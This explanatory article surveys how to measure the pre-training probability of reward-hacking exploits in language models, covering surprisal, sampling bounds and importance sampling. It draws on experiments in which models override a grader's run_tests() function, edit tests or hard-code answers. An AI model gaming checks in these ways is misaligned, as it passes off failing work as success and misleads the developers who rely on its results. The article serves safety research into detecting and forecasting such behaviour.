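# Measuring how far reward-hacking exploits lie from a model's behavior before reinforcement learning

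## What does it mean for an exploit to be far from a model's prior behavior?

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For large language models, RL is usually the last stage of training. Pretraining first teaches a model to predict text from an enormous collection. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate chosen examples, often a request followed by a good reply, which yields an instruction-tuned model. In RL, the model learns from the scores of its own attempts instead of from example replies.

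A model may collect reward through a loophole, without doing the task its developers intended. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the behavior itself an exploit. An exploit that spreads during reinforcement learning (RL) may be a habit the model already had, or something it had almost never produced before. This difference matters in practice because developers can find a habit by sampling the model before RL starts, but will miss a nearly absent behavior that way. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring how far the exploit is from the model's earlier behavior.

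A model's policy is its probability distribution over outputs or actions for a given input. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy; on a coding problem, it consists of the model's reasoning and its program. An outcome reward is a score for the finished rollout, typically 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, with no credit for intermediate steps. The starting policy is the policy just before the RL run begins.

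### Why the existence of a loophole settles little

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy reward, which is used in training. The pair is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point of true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

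Almost every imperfect reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. They also stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and propose that future work measure it in proportion to the probability that training encounters the policies involved. That probability depends on how the learning algorithm finds new behavior.

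### What RL can reinforce

Many reward-hacking experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). With an outcome reward it works like this:

1. For each prompt, sample a group of rollouts from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
2. Score every rollout.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
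4. Adjust the model's weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less so.

Suppose one of the eight rollouts in a group gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The successful rollout has an advantage of about 2.5, and the other seven have about −0.35 each. If six of the eight had succeeded, each success would have an advantage of only 0.54. If all eight receive the same score, every advantage is zero, which *RePO* (2025) notes weakens the learning signal. An exploit that appears in none of the rollouts gets no advantage, however high a reward the grader would have given it.

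On-policy RL, which trains on rollouts from the current policy, can directly reinforce only what that policy samples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can pull a model toward behavior it would never have produced, because someone else can write the examples. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares the two training objectives. Both adjust the log-probabilities of outputs, but in SFT the outputs come from a fixed outside source, while in RL they come from the model's own distribution and are weighted by advantage.

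Reinforcement learning directly reinforces only the rollouts it samples. All outputs depend on the same weights, though, so reinforcing one rollout also changes the probability of others that were not sampled. An exploit too unlikely to be sampled at step 0 may become likely enough by step 200, after training has strengthened a related, more common behavior.

An exploit can be out of reach without being impossible. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that a language model's final softmax layer ordinarily gives every finite output a positive probability, but many outputs are so unlikely that finite sampling will in practice never produce them. Distance is therefore a matter of degree, and whether an exploit is within reach depends on how many outputs the run samples. The GRPO runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) each lasted 300 steps,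 with 32 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, for a total of 76,800 rollouts. If the policy did not change during training, an exploit with a probability of one in ten thousand would appear about eight times in such a run, and one with a probability of one in ten million would have less than a 1% chance of appearing at all.

### A running example and four measures

Suppose a coding model is trained with RL, and its grader calls a test function on each program the model submits. The grader is carelessly set up, so if a program defines a function with the same name, the grader calls the program's version instead of its own. During training, the model learns to include a test function that approves anything, and it gets the reward whether or not its program works.

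How far did the model travel to get there? There are four ways to put a number on it:

- **Probability under the starting policy** is the chance that a rollout would have contained the exploit before the run began. Its negative logarithm, the surprisal, turns very small probabilities into manageable numbers.
- **KL divergence** measures how far the policy as a whole has moved, as the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the trained and the starting policy give to the trained policy's outputs.
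- **The number of coordinated steps** is how many separate things a rollout must get right together before the exploit pays anything.
- **Onset** is the training step at which the exploit's rate first passes a stated threshold.

Each of these is defined only for a chosen reference (the policy to measure from) and event (the set of outputs that counts as the exploit).

### Which model, and with which prompt?

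An exploit can be far from the behavior of one of a model's earlier checkpoints and close to that of another. *DeepSeekMath* instruction-tuned a pretrained model and then started RL from the instruction-tuned checkpoint. Other projects skip instruction tuning and start RL from the pretrained model itself, which *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) describes as "zero RL".

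*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows why the choice of baseline matters. In its environment, a model solves an arithmetic puzzle inside a small code project and can also tamper with the project's files. Of eight off-the-shelf models trained directly with RL, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others (SFT) on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, of which roughly 1.2% were cheats. Several then learned to exploit the tests within 100 RL steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a hacking rate above 96%. (Llama3.1-8B still stayed near zero.) Someone who compared the final Qwen model with the off-the-shelf version would attribute to RL a change that partly happened during SFT. SFT probably raised the starting probability of hacking, but by too little to see on an ordinary chart, because the models still entered RL with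 hacking rates near zero.

GRPO often includes a KL penalty for drifting from a "reference model", which *DeepSeekMath* describes as usually the initial SFT model. But the paper's iterative variant periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, so a KL figure logged in such a run covers only the drift since the last replacement.

The reference also includes the prompt, because a policy defines a separate output distribution for each input. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, changing only the prompt's wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Every version of the prompt forbade changing the tests, and the strictest also told the model to stop and report a flawed test instead of coding around it. The surprisal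 of cheating rose from 0.08 to 4.6 nats (units of the natural logarithm) with no change to the model. Sampling settings have a smaller effect. The hacking Qwen model of Khalifa and colleagues cheated in 96.3% of cases when it always chose the most likely next token, and in 85.0% when it sampled at a temperature of 1.

The right reference for measuring what a particular RL run did is the checkpoint that entered the run, sampled with the run's own prompts and sampling settings. The pretrained model is the better reference for judging whether the developer's whole training process after pretraining created the exploit.

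### Which outputs count as the exploit?

The probability of an exploit depends on whether the event is defined as one exact string, a family of equivalent exploits, or any exploit at all. In an invented example, one wording of the coding model's fake test function has a probability of 2 in a billion under the starting policy, and 50,000 wordings with the same average probability would work equally well. Together they have a probability of 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. The model also cheats in other ways, such as hard-coding the expected answers, in 0.49% of rollouts. If it never combines two methods, the probability of any exploit is 0.5%.

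| Event | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Expected count in 76,800 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact wording | 0.000000002 | 20.0 | 0.00015 |
| Any fake test function | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Any exploit | 0.005 | 5.3 | 384 |

Every row describes the same model. An analyst who defines the event as the exact text the trained model wrote can make nearly any exploit look extremely unlikely, just as any particular hand of cards looks unlikely once dealt. The analyst should define the event before seeing what the trained model wrote.

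Measuring the probability of a single string is rarely the right choice, because the reward depends on what the code does and not on its wording. Wu and colleagues, who study correct answers instead of exploits, add up the probabilities of all the correct completions to a question. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) likewise contrasts its forecasts for general classes of behavior with earlier work on one specific output. The non-profit research group EleutherAI, which has tried to estimate the probability of rare hacks, warns that so many different strings produce a hack that a search can easily miss the most likely ones.

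Defining a family of exploits too narrowly can mislead just as badly. Khalifa and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B model cheated almost exclusively by overriding the checking code, while a 3B model from the same series, which learned to cheat through RL alone, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. Counting only overridden checkers would give the 3B model a cheating rate of 0%, although it cheated about 60% of the time. Zhong and colleagues found four kinds of cheating on their impossible tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used each kind in more than 14% of their cheating transcripts on one task set, whereas the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

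Defining the event more broadly also has a drawback. Lyu and colleagues studied tricks that fool a language-model grader and sorted them into 14 families, such as answers made only of punctuation. The grader's acceptance rate for a family's typical string could differ from the family average by up to 67 percentage points. A broad family may therefore have a substantial probability under the starting policy and still consist largely of outputs that earn no reward. The useful event for predicting what RL will reinforce is the set of outputs that the grader rewards for the same underlying reason.

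### Agents that start from random weights

Much of the older reward-hacking literature concerns game-playing and robotic agents trained from random initialization, without pretraining. For these agents, the absolute probability of an exploit before training is not very informative, because the intended behavior is also very unlikely. Skalse and colleagues, for example, cite a boat that circles for bonus points instead of finishing its race. A random policy would almost never do either.

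Take a game with four possible moves per turn and a policy that picks among them evenly. A loophole that needs one specific sequence of 10 moves has a probability of about one in a million, or 14 nats of surprisal. An intended solution that needs 50 specific moves has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, or 69 nats. The loophole is remote from the starting policy and still 55 nats closer than the solution, and only that difference says anything about which one training is likely to meet first. (Real games accept many sequences, so both surprisals would be lower.)

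Pretrained language models can usually find the intended solution if given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports that on mathematics benchmarks, pretrained models given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem catch up with their RL-trained versions. On a hard graph-coloring task, Wu and colleagues found that a model answered 12% of questions correctly in one attempt before a long RL run and 96% after it, but both versions reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. When the intended solution is this easy to reach, an exploit's low probability is informative by itself, but otherwise it has to be compared with the probability of the intended solution. Wu and colleagues doubt that RL could draw advanced reasoning out of a model like GPT-2, a small system from 2019. For such a model on a hard problem, an exploit with a probability of one in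 a thousand could well be the most likely way to earn reward.

### Distance from the policy and surprise to the designers

An exploit can be more or less likely under the policy than the designers expected, but people often call it novel because nobody on the project anticipated it.

Some exploits are far from a model's prior behavior even though people knew about them in advance. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, all planted by the designers. Each type has a grader built to accept it, and the problem text contains hints. Qwen 3 models still learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. The 14 exploit families of Lyu and colleagues were also public knowledge before their experiments. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from their base policy, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, fell into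 any of these families, and control runs that started without planted examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

Other exploits surprise people even though they are common in the model. Khalifa and colleagues built their loopholes on purpose, but they had asked o4-mini for honest solutions to use as training material and noticed that it sometimes cheated when it could not find one. Their filter kept every solution that passed the tests, including the cheats. How clever an exploit looks is also a poor guide to how rare it is. One trick in the transcripts of Zhong and colleagues wraps a program's answer in an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. A human reviewer might call that ingenious, but it belongs to one of the four categories that GPT-5 used regularly.

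An exploit can occur without any intention to cheat. In later work, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on exploits and examined checkpoints during training. At an early checkpoint, 35 of 56 successful exploits came with reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". They looked accidental, as if ordinary reasoning had happened to end in code that fooled the grader.

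## How likely was the exploit before training?

The most direct way to answer this is to sample the model before RL starts. Give the starting policy the run's own prompts and sampling settings, collect n rollouts, and count the k rollouts that contain the exploit. The estimated exploit rate is k/n. Because k is often tiny, the rate needs an interval around it. Three formulas then turn the true rate p into more useful quantities:

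- **Surprisal** is −ln p in nats, or −log₂ p in bits. Each extra nat makes the exploit about 2.7 times rarer, and each extra bit makes it twice as rare.
- **The expected number of exploits in N rollouts** is Np.
- **The chance of at least one exploit in N rollouts** is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to 1 − e^(−Np) when p is small.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 rollouts contain an exploit. The estimated rate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the surprisal is 6.9 nats, or 10 bits. At that rate, 1,000 further rollouts would contain one exploit on average, and the chance of seeing at least one is 63%.

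The third formula is known as pass@k in coding and mathematics benchmarks. It gives the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, where success here means producing the exploit. If c of the n samples for a prompt contain the exploit, an unbiased estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible sets of k of the n samples that include at least one exploit.

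These formulas assume independent rollouts and a fixed rate. Training changes the rate, so the formulas describe the start of a run better than the end.

### What zero hits can rule out

If n samples contain no exploits, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no exploits in n samples is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.

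Lyu and colleagues, who studied strings that fool a language-model grader, took 4,000 samples for each combination of starting policy and problem set. A family of strings that never appeared in those samples could still have a rate as high as 0.075%, or 0.19 rollouts per training step of 256 rollouts. This was precise enough for their purpose, because every family that took hold in their main runs started at a rate at least ten times this bound.

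A stricter guarantee requires many samples. To show by sampling alone that a run of N rollouts should contain fewer than one exploit on average, a developer needs about 3N samples without an exploit. Importance sampling can reduce this number by drawing from a distribution where the exploit is common and reweighting the results.

### The overwrite-tests experiment

The invented coding model that replaces its grader's test function has a real counterpart. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) wanted a loophole that a small model would learn to exploit during RL without prompting or fine-tuning to encourage it. They trained Qwen3-4B, with reasoning mode off, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode.

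Each prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but did not show the function or mention that the model could replace it. If a response defined its own `run_tests()`, the grader used that version.

The researchers classified each response by whether its code passed the real tests, whether it defined its own test function, and whether it passed that function. A response counted as a reward hack if it failed the real tests but passed its own. Some responses tried to override the tests but failed even their own, while others overrode the tests although their solution was correct.

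Before RL, 0.09% of responses were hacks or attempted hacks. The team then trained the model with GRPO for 200 steps. After about 80 to 100 steps, hacks outnumbered correct solutions in every run the team observed. The model neutralized the tests by returning without checking anything, printing results instead of comparing them, or writing tests to match its own wrong answer.

The researchers then gave the test function other names to check whether the trained models had only memorized `run_tests()`. About 79% of responses were hacks. Another 14% were correct but also attempted the override, for a total of about 93%. The untrained model and a model trained without the loophole both hacked in about 0% of responses.

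The initial 0.09% is best compared with the final 93%, since both figures include overrides that were not needed or did not work. By that measure, the behavior became about a thousand times more common. The 79% figure uses a different definition of the exploit.

### Rare per answer, common per run

A rate of 0.09% corresponds to a surprisal of 7.0 nats, or 10.1 bits. Its significance for training depends on the number of rollouts per step. The post gives a batch size of 256, which could count prompts or rollouts. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), which uses the same environment, specifies 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each, so the 256 counts rollouts.

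The expected number of exploits is therefore 256 × 0.0009 = 0.23 per step, or about one every four steps. If the rate stayed constant, there would be a 99% chance of at least one exploit by step 20, and about 18 would be expected by step 80. A person reading a hundred answers from the starting model would probably see no exploits.

The estimate may be very imprecise. The team's test set had 113 problems, with ten samples for each. If the 0.09% comes from that evaluation, it represents one response out of 1,130, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.002% to 0.5%. At those rates, training would sample between one exploit every 170 steps, roughly, and slightly more than one per step. The low end is hard to reconcile with the training results, since many runs would then have reached step 100 without sampling any exploits.

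The 2026 follow-up repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, and all ten unmonitored runs on the standard problems ended in reward hacking. That gives a 95% lower bound of 74% (0.05^(1/10)) on the share of such runs that end in hacking. So the exploit rate was about 0.09% per answer from the starting model and between 74% and 100% per training run. The per-answer rate is relevant to someone who wants one answer from the starting model, and the per-run rate to a developer who is about to train it.

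Larger batches widen the gap between the two. With 64 rollouts per prompt instead of 16, a step would contain 1,024 rollouts and an expected 0.92 exploits. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on the same loophole and found that more rollouts per prompt can make hacking dominant earlier. They also suggest that this happens because more samples give a rare exploit more chances to appear and be reinforced.

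### Other rates measured before RL

The grader-fooling strings that Lyu and colleagues studied were rarer. Sampling eight responses to each of 21,845 problems produced 19 hits in 174,760 responses, a rate of 0.011%, or a surprisal of 9.1 nats. At 256 rollouts per step, the expected number of such strings is 0.028 per step, or one every 36 steps, and about eight over a whole run. One unplanted run produced five, which is well within chance variation, and exploitation never took hold.

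This rate is about eight times lower than in the overwrite experiment. The experiments also used different models, tasks, graders and learning rates, so the difference in rates does not establish that the threshold for learning an exploit lies between them. Lyu and colleagues' figure also combines 14 families, and the grader did not accept all of them.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports rates for exploits that the AI company planted. Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using a particular word. Before training, "whisper" appeared in 83.59% of stories, "midnight" in 1.56% and "Tuesday" in 0.16%. After 100 training steps with "Tuesday" as the rewarded word, it appeared in 47.7% of stories.

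The company concludes that there is "no rarity floor" for hacks, but its results provide little evidence about exploits that would appear only once in a hundred training runs. All the published starting frequencies are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the company took 640 samples and that only one story contained "Tuesday". One hit in 640 samples has a 95% interval of 0.004% to about 0.9%. If the batch size of 128 counts stories, a rate of 0.16% gives 0.2 hits per step, almost the same as in the overwrite experiment.

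Khalifa and colleagues measured how many of the solutions that passed visible tests were cheats, such as programs with the expected answers written in. They gave models HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. Before the team trained the models, cheats made up 3% of the passing solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 4% of those from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The rate per rollout would be lower, because its denominator would also include solutions that failed the visible tests.

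| Starting policy and exploit | Rate before RL | Surprisal (nats) | Expected per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, any of 14 grader-fooling families (Lyu and colleagues) | 0.011% | 9.1 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-4B, overriding the tests (*Steering RL Training*) | 0.09% | 7.0 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, "Tuesday" (Prime Intellect) | 0.16% | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, "midnight" (Prime Intellect) | 1.56% | 4.2 | 2 |
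| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating on visible tests (Khalifa and colleagues) | 3% of solutions that pass them | 3.5 | No RL on these problems |
| Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, "whisper" (Prime Intellect) | 83.59% | 0.2 | 107 |

### What an average hides

An average exploit rate of 0.09% could mean that every prompt has that rate, or that nine out of 1,000 prompts have a rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of zero. Both cases give the same expected number of exploits over a full pass through the prompts, but they differ in how likely a prompt is to produce at least one exploit. With 16 rollouts per prompt, that chance is 1.4% for every prompt in the even case. In the concentrated case, it is 81% for each of the nine prompts and averages only 0.7% over all prompts. Putting the average rate into the pass@k formula therefore overstates the average pass@k whenever prompts have different rates.

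The order of the prompts also matters more in the concentrated case. The overwrite experiment had 992 training problems and used 16 per step, so one pass took 62 steps. If only nine problems had any probability of producing the exploit, a random order would typically reach one of them within the first ten steps, but an unlucky order could put them all at the end.

Deng and colleagues measured how often the model exploited the overwrite loophole before RL, drawing 1,024 samples on each problem. Two of their training orders sorted the problems by this rate, one from most to least prone to hacking and the other in reverse. Even with this many samples, the estimates are coarse. A problem with no exploits in 1,024 samples could still have a rate of up to 0.29%, three times the average in the original experiment.

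Ordinary confidence intervals are also too narrow when the exploit rate varies between prompts. Ten samples from each of 100 problems give less information about the average rate than one sample from each of 1,000 problems. Resampling whole problems instead of individual responses gives a more accurate interval. Surprisal should be calculated from the average rate, because the average of per-prompt surprisals is infinite if any prompt has an estimated rate of zero.

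Sampling settings can reduce an exploit's probability to zero. If the exploit depends on one token with a probability of 1% at a temperature of 1, and the only alternative has 99%, lowering the temperature to 0.7 reduces the 1% to about 0.14%. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95%, so it excludes the exploit token. Deng and colleagues generated rollouts with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p threshold of 0.95. Lyu and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and no top-p cutoff, so the two teams sampled from differently shaped distributions.

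Hints in the prompt can raise the exploit rate. *Steering RL Training* also tried two loopholes in which the prompt displayed an editable test function and asked the model to include it in its response. The untrained model already exploited these at a noticeable rate, which is partly why the team preferred the version that only mentioned the function's name. The team also looked for system prompts that would make the untrained model hack more, including one that described the loophole outright. A rate measured with such a prompt shows what the model can do when pointed toward the exploit. For a training run without hints, the relevant measure is the model's propensity, which is its exploit rate without them.

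A detector's false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases of a rare exploit. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest responses and the true exploit rate is 0.09%, then 10,000 responses will produce about 9 real hits and 100 false ones, making the measured rate about twelve times too high. Lyu and colleagues checked their detectors on 12,500 reference solutions and found no false alarms. By the rule of three, that still allows a false-alarm rate of up to 0.024%, about double the exploit rate they measured. They also had two people label 150 responses from their training evaluations, and the detectors' results matched their labels on all of them. When there are only 19 hits, someone can read them all.

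The estimate also depends on how the detector defines a hack. In a second environment, Deng and colleagues showed the model a few example tests and rewarded any program that passed them. They counted a program as a hack only if it passed every example and failed every hidden test. A looser rule, such as failing at least one hidden test, would have counted many honest mistakes as hacks. Among programs that passed only the examples, flawed but genuine attempts were fairly common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually dominated training.

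### How much rarer than a correct solution?

A model can usually earn the reward without the exploit. In the overwrite experiment, the starting model solved about 20% of the training problems, so a correct solution had a surprisal of 1.6 nats. The override had a surprisal of 7.0 nats. The difference of 5.4 nats means the model produced roughly 220 correct solutions for each override.

This comparison can matter more than the exploit's absolute rate because, under GRPO, an exploit's advantage shrinks as more of the other rollouts in its group succeed. An exploit with a probability of 0.1% is therefore reinforced much more strongly on problems that the model cannot solve. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones.

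Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, put the ratio at the center of a mathematical account. They consider a grader that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Their main quantity is the log-odds, ln(p_hack/p_correct), which equals the surprisal of a correct response minus the surprisal of a hack. In an idealized version of RL without sampling noise, two terms determine whether the log-odds rise:

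- **Hack bias** is never negative. For given learning directions, it grows in proportion to the hacks' share of all accepted responses, because a larger share gives hacks more weight in each update.
- **Leakage** can have either sign. It is positive when the change that makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones also favors hacks over correct responses.

The starting share of hacks among accepted responses made a large difference in their simulations of a simple one-step decision problem. At 10%, training raised both reward and correctness. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The researchers also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on equal numbers of correct responses and hacks, along with some rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

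In the overwrite experiment, overrides took over every run even though they initially made up less than 0.5% of the responses that could earn the main reward, far below the 10% that was harmless in the simulation. One likely reason is that the 20% average includes problems the model almost never solved, where few correct solutions competed with the exploit. Another is that the same fake test function works on every problem, while a correct solution usually works on only one, so reinforcing the override on one problem can make it more likely on all the others.

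Making correct solutions more common seemed to reduce hacking. When Wong and colleagues replaced the standard problems with easier ones, of which the starting model solved 49%, the share of unmonitored runs in which the model hacked fell from 100% to 60%. With ten runs in each condition, this result is suggestive but not conclusive.

The ratio is less informative when the exploit earns a bonus on top of the reward for the task. Prime Intellect gave a hidden bonus for the word "silver" while varying the difficulty of a set of writing instructions. The word appeared in half of all responses after 38 steps when the instructions were almost impossible to satisfy, after 58 or 77 steps when the model could gradually improve at them, and after 47 or 51 steps when the model already satisfied them perfectly. In that last case, all responses had the same score on the visible task, so training could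 only reinforce the hidden bonus.

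## How can the probability be estimated when sampling finds no exploit?

If a developer samples the starting policy 10,000 times and finds no exploit, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.03% on the exploit rate. The true rate could be just under that limit or a million times smaller. Over a run of 76,800 rollouts, the expected number of exploits could therefore be about 23 or almost none. Direct sampling can narrow this range only with many more samples. Several research groups have tried to estimate the rate with fewer, usually by sampling from a different model that produces the behavior often and then correcting for the difference between the two models.

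### Importance sampling

The standard correction is importance sampling. It needs a proposal, which is a second distribution that produces exploits more often than the policy does. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw m outputs from the proposal.
2. Check which of them contain the exploit.
3. Give each exploit a weight p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the probability of that exact output under the policy and q(y) is its probability under the proposal.
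4. Add up the weights and divide by m.

The estimate is (1/m) Σ E(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ), where E(yᵢ) is 1 if output i contains the exploit and 0 if it does not. The ratio p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ) is easy to compute for language models, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The exploit's total probability is much harder to compute, because it is a sum over every text that contains the exploit.

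Here is an invented example with five draws:

| Draw | Exploit? | Probability under the policy | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.000002 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | No | | | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.000006 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | No | | | 0 |

The weights add up to 0.0006, so the estimated exploit rate is 0.0006/5, or 0.012%. Five direct samples would almost certainly have contained no exploits.

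The method is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true rate. The proposal produces text y with probability q(y), and each draw of y contributes p(y)/q(y), so its expected contribution is p(y). Summing p(y) over all exploit texts gives the exploit's probability. The only condition is that the proposal gives some probability to every exploit the policy could produce.

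### Why the estimate is usually too low

An unbiased estimate can still be far too low almost every time. Suppose a policy produces exploits in 0.1% of rollouts, nearly always by accident. The developer, expecting deliberate cheating, builds a proposal that cheats deliberately half the time:

| Kind of exploit | Probability under the policy | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
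| Deliberate | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.00002 |
| Accidental | 0.00099 | 0.0001 | 9.9 |

With 1,000 draws, there is a 90% chance that the proposal produces no accidental exploits. The estimate is then about 0.001%, a hundred times too low. In the other 10% of cases, at least one accidental exploit appears, and its huge weight makes the estimate at least ten times too high. The estimate is correct on average, but a developer who runs the procedure once will probably conclude that the exploit is a hundred times rarer than it is.

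Importance sampling needs roughly e^D draws, according to *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015). Here D is a KL divergence, the average log-ratio between an exploit's probability among the policy's exploits and its probability under the proposal, taken over exploits that the policy itself would produce. The result holds if the log-ratios do not vary too much. With far fewer draws, the estimate is probably too low. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draws do not yet include the samples whose weights account for most of the probability.

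In the example, D is about 9.1, so the proposal needs around 8,700 draws. By the same theory, direct sampling needs about 1,000, which is one divided by the exploit's probability. So a proposal that produces exploits half the time can need far more draws than direct sampling if those exploits aren't the ones the model is most likely to produce.

The usual error bar doesn't show whether the sample has missed an outcome with a large weight. In a batch of 1,000 draws without an accidental exploit, every nonzero weight is 0.00002, so the estimate looks very precise. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that this kind of variance check can pass at a sample size unrelated to the problem's difficulty. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, because a large share indicates that the estimate has not settled. But they also give a counterexample in which a single outcome has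 about half the target probability and the proposal almost never draws it, so this check also passes until that outcome is drawn.

One safeguard is to draw half the samples from the policy itself. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for weighting samples from such a mixture. With this equal split, no weight can exceed 2, so if n draws contain no exploits, the true rate is below about 6/n with 95% confidence. This restores an upper bound, but it takes twice as many draws as direct sampling would need for the same bound.

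### Reasoning interpolation

In 2026, EleutherAI tested importance sampling on reward hacks, using 1,200 coding problems and its 26 planted exploit types. For example, one flawed grader skips all tests if the program contains a certain string, and another passes the expected answer to any function that has a parameter with the right name. EleutherAI kept only problems that DeepSeek Chat V3 could not solve. It used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-OSS-20b on 14 of the exploit types, then measured how often the model's checkpoints produced exploits of ten other types. It dropped the remaining two types because their problems were of poor quality.

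The proposal came from a technique that EleutherAI calls reasoning interpolation:

1. Fine-tune a second copy of GPT-OSS-20b, the donor, on exploits of the test types, with no reasoning before the answer.
2. Let the donor reason and then answer. It still produced exploits in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning usually revealed the plan.
3. Place the opening words of that reasoning at the start of the subject model's reasoning, and let the subject model finish.
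4. If the result is an exploit, weight it by the opening's probability under the subject model divided by its probability under the donor. The rest needs no correction, because the subject model wrote it.

Fine-tuning did not directly train the donor's reasoning, so EleutherAI expected that reasoning to remain natural for the subject model, and it was more natural than the alternatives. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor had an average log-probability of −15.8 nats under the subject model and led to exploits 4.1% of the time. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged −28.8 nats and led to exploits 0.5% of the time. Openings from a fine-tuned Qwen model led to exploits almost as often as the donor's, at 3.8%, but averaged −44.5 nats. Longer openings lead to exploits more often but are less probable. At 100 words, the donor's openings led to exploits 18.6% of the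 time and averaged −145.9 nats.

EleutherAI compared the estimates with rates from direct sampling, using 64 attempts per problem at the first five checkpoints and three at the others:

| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Rate from direct sampling | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | About 100,000 times too low |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0030 | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0045 | 90,000 times too low |
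| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.011 | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4 times too high |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 times too high |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.8 times too high |

The direct rate at checkpoint 1 is based on only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.002% to 0.07%. Even if the true rate were at the bottom of that interval, the estimate would be about 8,000 times too low. The estimates are also unstable, falling by a factor of 1,000 between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the actual rate rose by half. Each early estimate came from between one and ten successful exploits with very unequal weights. The last three estimates exceed 1, the maximum for a probability, which can happen because each estimate is an average of weights.

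Because of these errors, a very low estimate cannot show that an RL run is unlikely to produce a reward hacker, which is how EleutherAI had hoped to use it. For a run of 76,800 rollouts, the estimate at checkpoint 1 predicts 0.0002 exploits, while the rate from direct sampling predicts 22.

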